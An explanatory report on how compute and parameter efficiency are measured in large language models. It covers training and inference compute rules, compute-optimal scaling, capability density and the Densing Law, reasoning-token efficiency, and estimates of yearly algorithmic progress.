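# How competition over compute and parameter efficiency affects frontier AI capabilities and safety

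## What are parameters and compute, and why do developers try to save them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents that write software or search the web. The companies that build these models compete to get more capability from less hardware and money.

Parameters and compute determine most of a model's cost. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the number of parameters is the model's size. Compute is the arithmetic a computer does to train or run the model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

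### From text to a working model

Software first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which pass through many layers of simple units. The parameters, also called weights, set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Training sets the parameters automatically, adjusting them whenever the model makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Some developers publish the file of finished parameters, and these models are called open-weight because anyone can download, run and alter them. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to the developer's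 servers.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. A loss of 1.9 means, roughly, that the model gives the actual next token a probability of 15%.

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers fix that in post-training, partly by showing the model good answers and partly by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because software can check the answers. Many recent models also learned through RL to write out a chain of thought,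 the reasoning that precedes the answer.

Inference means using the trained model. The model computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

### Two rules of thumb for compute

For every token it processes, a model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put training at 6N operations per token. With D training tokens, the rules are:

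training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. These figures roughly match the middle-sized model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Running the model takes 140 billion operations per token, so inference compute equals training compute once it has processed 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on. That is 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and about 64 answers for each of them would reach that total.

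Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of their network. For these models, N in both rules is the number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of one such model, Trinity Large, as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Using its total of 400 billion parameters instead would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

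Both rules leave out some computation, mainly the work of relating the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives the missing terms and shows that their share of the total shrinks as models grow. The rules therefore work well for large models and texts of ordinary length, but their estimates are too low for small models that handle very long texts.

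### What "compute-optimal" means

A developer with a fixed training budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text, since 6ND cannot exceed the budget. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

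L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding in the printed values added to the error. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, though B in particular is very uncertain. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by about 22%.

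A model is compute-optimal when no other split of its training compute between parameters and tokens would give a lower loss. Because α and β are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for a tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new split, which required no faster chips, gave the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.75 to 4, with larger gains for larger models.

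The optimal ratio can differ from 20 tokens per parameter. Meta concluded from its experiments that 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens were roughly optimal for its largest Llama 3 model, which is nearly 39 tokens per parameter. Researchers are also still revising the formula. On one large set of training runs, the version in *Skaling* (2026) roughly halves the prediction error within the range of the data.

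*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out a more basic limitation, which is that the ratio minimises training loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. The table compares the 70-billion-parameter example with a model trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter. The losses are calculated from the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

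| | Smaller model, more text | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 230 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 4.6 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Predicted loss | 1.93 | 1.92 |
| Operations per token at inference | 140 billion | 460 billion |
| Memory for parameters at 16 bits each | 140 GB | 460 GB |

These losses are extrapolated well beyond the models used to fit the formula, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. Still, the trade-off is clear enough, with the smaller model having a loss about 0.01 higher but costing less than a third as much to run. This is why developers overtrain, which means training a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal.

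### Why developers economise

Memory is a separate limit from compute. The chips that run a model need quick access to all of its parameters, including those not used for a given token. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 to 35 gigabytes, which is still too much for a phone or an ordinary laptop. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 4 gigabytes, which many phones can hold. Memory also limits data centres, because it has become expensive. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that manufacturers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts.

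Reasoning multiplies the compute needed for each answer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it uses 21 times the compute of the answer alone. Reinforcement learning (RL) multiplies this again because the model has to write many attempts at each problem to be scored. If a developer samples 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, one problem takes as much writing as 640 ordinary thousand-token answers, not counting the training update. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, so developers can hardly give up reasoning. They can instead reduce the compute used per token or the number of tokens.

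Developers also try to save compute because chips are expensive. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Much of this spending is hard to cut. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that the company has multi-billion-dollar commitments to cloud providers while its customers can leave at any time.

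How scarce chips are depends on who is buying. For most of 2026, large AI companies and cloud providers reserved nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years, which left little for anyone else. In November, contract prices for renting Nvidia's top chips fell by 10%, the first monthly drop on record for most of them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out chips and uses them, replied that only small clusters were getting cheaper and that rents for large, fast ones were still rising. Musk has an interest in high rents, but his claim fits SpaceX's own pricing. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company had cut its rates for smaller clusters by 20% to 35%, to about what its big customers already paid. Frontier developers, who need the large clusters, may not have benefited much from the price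 drop yet.

Chinese developers face a legal limit on top of the commercial one. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, data centres need a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that cannot buy or rent more compute has to use what it has more efficiently.

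### Why it is a race, and which race

Developers race to cut costs because one developer's savings put pressure on the others. A company that halves its cost per token can undercut its rivals, or keep its prices and use the spare compute to build a stronger model. Open-weight models add to the pressure because any firm with suitable hardware can run one and sell access to it, if the licence allows.

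The pressure to save compute is visible in prices. By Parekh's figures, rents for one widely used Nvidia chip rose 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A seller facing both changes would need about 2.9 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time for revenue to rise as much as rent. Anthropic may have accepted lower margins or used other chips instead, so this figure doesn't measure its actual efficiency gain.

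People use the word "efficiency" for three different contests.

One way developers compete is by trying to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a certain score on a programming test, with the least money or compute. Price cuts on models that are already good enough for a job are part of this competition.

Developers also compete to have the strongest model at a given size. They compare models with similar parameter counts, often because those models fit the same device, and some researchers express this comparison as a single number called capability density. Meta described its smaller Llama 3 models as "best-in-class" on this basis, but its own results were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama beat Google's slightly larger Gemma 2 by 51.9 to 44.3 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but trailed it by 69.4 to 72.3 on one version of a broad knowledge test.

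In the remaining contest, developers try to build the strongest model overall on a fixed compute budget, and they can choose any model size. Chinchilla beat Gopher this way. Success in this contest can advance frontier capabilities, whereas finding a cheaper way to reach an existing capability mostly lets more people afford it.

The 230-billion-parameter model in the table is slightly better if the budget covers only training, but the 70-billion-parameter model can be the better choice if the budget must also cover generating billions of answers.

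## What does "reasoning per parameter" measure?

"Reasoning per parameter" is the design aim of getting as much problem-solving ability as possible from a model of a given size. Developers have no agreed formula for it, and similar phrases in their announcements refer to different quantities.

In *Gemma 4*, its April 2026 announcement of a family of open-weight models, Google claimed an "unprecedented level of intelligence-per-parameter". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page supports this with a chart that plots each model's Elo rating, a summary of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, against its total parameters. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma is rated 1451, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, nearly four times as large, is rated 1354. The chart shows which model is better for its size, but dividing the rating by the size would mean little because an Elo scale has no natural zero.

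xAI, the developer of Grok, used "intelligence density" for something else. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), the charts under that heading plot test scores against thinking tokens, and the company reports that the model matched Grok 4 with 40% fewer of them. The Chinese developer StepFun uses the same phrase in *Step 3.5 Flash Base* for a mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion parameters, of which each token uses 11 billion. Its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), compares the model with others by active parameters, whereas Google's chart uses totals.

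### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, developed the most complete formula. They compare a model with a family of reference models that share one training recipe, and work out how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. Dividing that size by the model's real size gives its capability density:

ρ = f⁻¹(S) / N

N is the model's number of parameters and S is its score. The function f gives a reference model's score from its size, and f⁻¹ gives the size from the score. A density of 2 means the model does as well as a reference model with twice its parameters.

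Finding f directly would require many large reference models, since small ones do little better than guessing on hard tests. Xiao and colleagues therefore fitted it in two steps. For the first, they trained models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and measured how badly each one predicted the correct answers to the test questions, including worked solutions that GPT-4o had written. They fitted this loss to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

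L = a/N^α + b/D^β

This is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues without the constant E. The second step links loss to score. Here they used finished and half-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 series, which are large enough to get meaningful scores, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

S = d + c/(1 + e^(−γ(L − l)))

The lowest possible score is d, the highest is c + d, and l is the loss at which the score is halfway between them. When γ is negative, the score falls as the loss rises. Models with under 4 billion parameters were enough to fit this curve, which then predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

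The loss depends on the number of training tokens, D, as well as the number of parameters, N. Xiao and colleagues therefore fix D at 1 trillion tokens for the reference models, so that each score corresponds to one model size.

An example with invented constants shows the calculation. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100%, l is 0.5, γ is −10, and a reference model with N billion parameters has a loss of 0.5/N^(1/3) + 0.1 after 1 trillion tokens. A score of 80% then corresponds to a loss of 0.361. Subtracting the 0.1 due to limited data leaves 0.261, which a reference model reaches at 7 billion parameters. A model that scores 80% with 3.5 billion parameters therefore has a density of 7/3.5 = 2. The table repeats this for higher scores.

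| Score | Loss | Size of matching reference model | Density of a 3.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.361 | 7 billion | 2.0 |
| 85% | 0.327 | 11 billion | 3.1 |
| 90% | 0.280 | 21 billion | 6.1 |
| 95% | 0.206 | 106 billion | 30 |

Raising a score from 90% to 95% multiplies the density by five, so density becomes unreliable once models have nearly saturated a benchmark. Leaked test questions distort it at lower scores too. If leaks raise a score from 80% to 85%, the density rises by half although the model is no more capable. Other constants would give different figures, but any S-shaped curve flattens near its maximum, so small score gains there would still change the density a lot.

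Xiao and colleagues tried to limit leaks by testing only base models, which have not gone through post-training, because post-training data can resemble the tests. They acknowledge that many developers now mix such data into pretraining too, but they don't solve that problem.

### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models, starting with Meta's Llama 1 from February 2023. They used five benchmarks covering broad knowledge (MMLU), logic (BBH), mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Llama 1 had a density below 0.1. The densest recent models, including MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3, which means that MiniCPM-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, did about as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

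They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far:

ln ρ_max = A × t + B

Time t is in days, and A was estimated at about 0.007. Density therefore doubles every ln 2/0.007 ≈ 99 days, a trend named the Densing Law. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, expands the analysis to 51 models and extends it to April 2025. Its doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows about elevenfold a year, rather than thirteenfold as in the earlier estimate.

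The 2024 version lists nine authors, five of them affiliated with ModelBest, the company behind the small MiniCPM models. The method also depends on MiniCPM, which supplied the training text for the reference models and the curve relating loss to score. ModelBest benefits if buyers judge models by density instead of total ability. None of this makes the trend wrong, but Xiao and colleagues note that other benchmarks or reference models would change the growth rate, so an independent estimate with a different reference family would be useful.

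Another objection is that density may have risen simply because developers have been spending more compute on training small models, a possibility Benjamin and Lawrence raise in the blog post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. The reference models use a fixed 1 trillion training tokens, while Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By a rough estimate from the corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, which gives it a density of 2.9 without any improvement in method. With 1.4 trillion tokens, its density would be 1.2.

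The extra text therefore accounts for about a 2.4-fold rise, whereas the highest density rose more than thirtyfold. This is only an approximation, because the formula predicts loss on general text, not test answers. Still, most of the growth probably came from other sources, such as better data, better methods or training aimed at the tests. The objection does show that density is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency, which is about how much training compute is needed to reach a given capability.

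Xiao and colleagues also conclude that a model half the size can match the current state of the art after about three months. That follows only if large models can become as dense as small ones. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was among the strongest open models at the time but not among the densest, which they attribute to the difficulty of training such a large model fully. Their largest purpose-trained reference model had under a billion parameters, so the evidence is much better for small models than for frontier models. Shrinking a model doesn't reliably make it denser either, as most of the pruned or distilled models they checked were less dense than the originals.

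### Counting tokens and operations

Parameter counts also don't reflect how long a model reasons. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics problems from AIME 2025. The model got 43% right at its low reasoning setting, 57% at medium and 80% at high. Its parameters were the same each time, so its "reasoning per parameter" nearly doubled from low to high just because it wrote more.

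Long reasoning can cancel the compute savings from a small model. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2N operations per token, so a 4-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens uses about 1.6 × 10^14 operations. A 32-billion-parameter model that solves the same problem in 2,000 tokens uses about 1.3 × 10^14. The real gap would be wider, because this estimate leaves out attention, the work of relating tokens to one another. Prucs and colleagues broke down the compute for three models and found that attention took about 2% at 512 tokens and over half at 32,000.

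The main analysis plots accuracy against estimated inference compute for 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The best models form a frontier, meaning that no other model scores higher with the same compute or less. Mixture-of-experts models held most of this frontier. Some small models also reached it by reasoning at length, but the gains from extra compute fell sharply beyond a certain point. Nearly all models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones.

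A chart like this is more useful than a single number. Prucs and colleagues also calculate an efficiency score, which divides average accuracy by the logarithm of the compute. A model with 60% accuracy at 10^14 operations scores 60/14 = 4.3. One with 70% at 10^15 scores 4.7, so it counts as more efficient even though it uses ten times the compute for ten more percentage points.

Capability per token is easier to measure, since developers of closed models report token counts even when they hide the reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles in which the model follows a series of changes to several people and then answers a question about one of them. It measured efficiency as correct answers per thousand tokens written. The models' rankings by accuracy and by efficiency had a correlation of only 0.63, where 1 would mean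 identical rankings.

OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 76% and 75% of the time, but o4-mini wrote an average of 6,232 tokens and Gemini wrote 14,416. The study also separates the causes of low efficiency. Gemini often ran out of its token budget before answering, while many weaker models finished in time but got the answer wrong.

Correct answers per token is a bad target if used alone. A model that guesses in 100 tokens and is right 30% of the time produces 3 correct answers per thousand tokens, while GPT-5, with 92% accuracy and 6,897 tokens per puzzle, produces 0.13. Kaiser and colleagues also point out that the number of generated tokens does not measure operations, delay or energy. A token from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about a hundred times the compute of one from a model with 1 billion.

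### Dollars and watts

For a buyer, the cost of a correct answer is often the most practical figure, and a low token price can be misleading. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models available in mid-2025 generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes made them more expensive per question. The test used only a handful of problems in each category, so the exact range is uncertain. Individual models could differ by more: on one problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, compared with 268 for gpt-oss-120b.

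Prices also reflect business decisions. xAI reported that Grok 4 Fast matched Grok 4's performance at a 98% lower price. Grok 4 Fast used 40% fewer tokens, which alone would lower the price by only 40%, so the price per token must have fallen to about a thirtieth of Grok 4's. The announcement gives no parameter count, so outsiders can't tell how much of this drop came from a smaller model and how much from a lower profit margin. How closely the models matched also depends on the test. They were nearly equal on AIME 2025, at 92.0% and 91.7%, but scores that high leave little room for improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, Grok 4 Fast scored 20.0% and Grok 4 scored 25.4%.

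Capability per watt matters for phones, which have small batteries, and for data centres that cannot get more electricity. A watt is a rate of energy use, so a fair comparison also needs the time taken. Suppose a phone draws 5 watts for 60 seconds to answer a question, using 300 joules. A data-centre chip might draw 700 watts for 10 seconds but answer 100 questions at once, using 70 joules for each. The phone would then use over four times as much energy per answer, despite drawing far less power.

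Correct answers per joule would therefore be the better measure, but it depends on the chip and how many requests the chip handles at once, as well as on the model. Operation counts are a poor substitute because moving parameters out of memory also takes energy. Google says its smallest Gemma 4 models preserve battery life, but its announcement gives no figure for energy per answer.

### Which parameters to count

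For mixture-of-experts models, the choice between total and active parameters can reverse a ranking. In tests by Prucs and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 77% of the AIME 2025 problems and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 83%. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. The smaller model's score is about seven times as high per billion total parameters, but the larger model's score is almost 50% higher per billion active parameters.

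Which count is appropriate depends on how the model will be used. A phone maker has to consider total parameters, which must all fit in memory, while a cloud provider with memory to spare may care more about active parameters, which determine compute. For Step 3.5 Flash, the two counts differ by a factor of 18. At the rate described by the Densing Law, density would take more than a year to grow that much, so a developer can appear to make a year of progress just by switching from total to active parameters.

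Some models also have an "effective" parameter count. Google calls its two smallest Gemma 4 models E2B and E4B, for effective sizes of 2 and 4 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Gemma 4*, quotes the technical explanation that each layer has its own small set of numbers for every token. The model looks these numbers up instead of multiplying by all of them, so they add little compute, but the device still has to store them.

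Active parameters can also understate compute. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, placed Inkling 2 Mini on the frontier of intelligence against active parameters. Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once. It therefore performs more than two operations per active parameter for each token, and a model with the same number of active parameters but no loop would need less compute.

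### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Averages over several benchmarks combine reasoning with factual recall, and the two may depend on model size in different ways. A model can use one method to solve any number of equations, but it has to store an obscure date to recall it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. Specifying a year known only to lie between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. Published estimates put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so storing that one fact takes about two to five parameters, however good the training method is.

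Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. If the Densing Law applied to these facts, newer models should have beaten older ones of the same size by about 1.3 percentage points for each month between their releases. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

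Benjamin and Lawrence reanalyzed an earlier version of the paper and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li had also used the test to estimate the sizes of closed models, and their corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. They consider neither figure reliable. But every check they tried still showed a lack of progress in factual recall at a given size. They reasonably reject Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, since Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts.

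Total parameters also predicted the factual knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did. A model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, can therefore hold far more factual knowledge than an ordinary 11-billion-parameter model. Comparing the two by active parameters leaves out the other 185 billion, which make the extra knowledge possible.

Reasoning seems to need far fewer parameters, at least for mathematics. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* reports that MobileLLM-R1, with 950 million parameters, scored 15.5% on AIME, while two general-purpose models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters scored under 1%. Only MobileLLM-R1 was trained specifically for reasoning, so the comparison mainly shows how much training matters at that size. It does not show that a tiny model can reason as well as a large one, and 15.5% is a low score.

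In 2026 the company Thinking Machines released Inkling Small, which has less than a third of the parameters of its earlier model, Inkling. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 87% for Inkling, but did worse on factual knowledge and agent tasks.

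A small model can make up for some missing knowledge by searching the web. In xAI's search tests, Grok 4 Fast answered 95% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, and Grok 4 answered 94%. These scores depend on the search engine as well as the model, and a model on a phone without a connection can use only the knowledge it has stored.

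## How fast is AI becoming more efficient, and where do the gains come from?

Researchers usually express progress in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly gain. They take the training compute that developers once needed to reach a certain score and divide it by the compute they need a year later:

yearly gain = F(S, t) / F(S, t + 1)

F(S, t) is the least training compute needed to reach score S in year t. If a score took 10^25 FLOP last year and takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP now, the gain is 5×. A steady gain of 3× a year halves the compute needed every 7.6 months, and 10× a year halves it every 3.6 months. The formula doesn't include parameter count, so its results are not directly comparable with the Densing Law.

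Published estimates range from under 2× to about 60× a year, partly because researchers are asking different questions.

One measure of progress in efficiency is how fast the best training recipes improve, where a recipe includes the model's design, the training method and the data. A leading developer needs this figure to judge how much better its models can get without more chips. Developers can measure it from the loss curves of their own training runs, while outsiders have to infer it from finished models.

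Other studies measure catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a score falls once the best models have reached it. Catch-up tends to be faster. A follower already knows that the score is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs, and the usual count excludes the compute used to build that stronger model. The first model to reach the score may also have used far more compute than necessary.

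Buyers care most about how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. This is the price of running a model, not training it, and it reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as more efficient models.

### Estimates for training compute

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and co-authors fitted a formula relating a model's performance to its parameters, training data and date, and found that pretraining efficiency rose about 3× a year. Ho has since criticised this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval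 runs from 1.5× to 64×. The original data also end before reasoning models appeared, so the 3× figure is best treated as a historical estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered newer models. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. They therefore combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, a method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then assumed that capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

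C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama gives an average k of 0.168. The comparison is within generations since each generation used one recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, so the yearly efficiency gain is about 6×.

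That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

Ho and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need k, looking within narrow bands of capability for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The estimated efficiency gains ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They trust this method less because a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

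The highest of the well-known estimates also comes from direct comparison. It appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher matched Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The resulting rates of progress had a weighted average of 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×, and a median of 16×.

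Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate this pace. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40× efficiency gain per year. But the newer model uses more compute to run because it reasons at length and writes many more tokens. This extra inference compute, which the 40× estimate leaves out, offsets part of the saving in training.

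A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When later models match such a model with much less compute, the apparent gain partly measures how inefficient the earlier model was. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at about 16×. Three score levels that neither model affects had also shown gains of 16× to 26×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong.

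The critic's other complaint, that estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, is harder to answer. A method that unstable can't support a precise figure. Developers may also have trained newer models more specifically for the benchmarks. Still, the two made similar predictions for the following year. Scher predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. A catch-up rate of 10× to 20× a year seems better supported than 60×.

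Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that efficiency was improving 10× a year across all kinds of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. Post-training is the least certain part, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training without explaining how it got there. Early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly 10× on some mathematics and science tests.

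### The falling price of a score

Prices have fallen faster than the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, by most estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40× a year, and the rate for other milestones ranged from 9× to 900× a year. The fastest drops were the most recent at the time, so it was unclear whether they would last. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13× a year.

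The 40× figure is for the price per token, so it doesn't account for the extra tokens reasoning models generate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, and finds that the cost of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. The fall is about 3× a year after the paper restricts the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

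This inference figure matches the older one for pretraining, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes a good case that the match is a coincidence. The post attributes the inference gain mostly to distillation, in which developers use ever better large models to train small ones. The small models then reach scores that used to require large ones.

### Why some gains grow with scale

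If efficiency improved 10× a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall a millionfold in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, came out almost six years apart, and Epoch AI points out that their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a total efficiency gain of 22,000× from 2012 to 2023. During those years, developers replaced LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward, with Transformers, which relate the tokens in a text directly to one another. They also made many smaller changes, such as better ways of adjusting the parameters during training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

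Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without several changes, including the move to Transformers. Together, the changes they tested gave an efficiency gain of 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76×, still nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

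Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the amount of compute. The loss followed these two curves, where F is again training compute:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/F^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/F^0.093

The 1.9 is irreducible loss, like E in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The rest of the loss shrinks faster with compute for the Transformer because its exponent is larger. At equal loss, the Transformer's compute advantage grows roughly as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at a modest target loss and 29× at a lower one.

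When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352× efficiency gain. The better split between parameters and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, which turns a product into a sum, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the switch and the better split together account for 88%.

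Measured efficiency can therefore keep improving without new inventions. If developers had only trained the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year since 2017, their models would still have seemed to become more efficient every year compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

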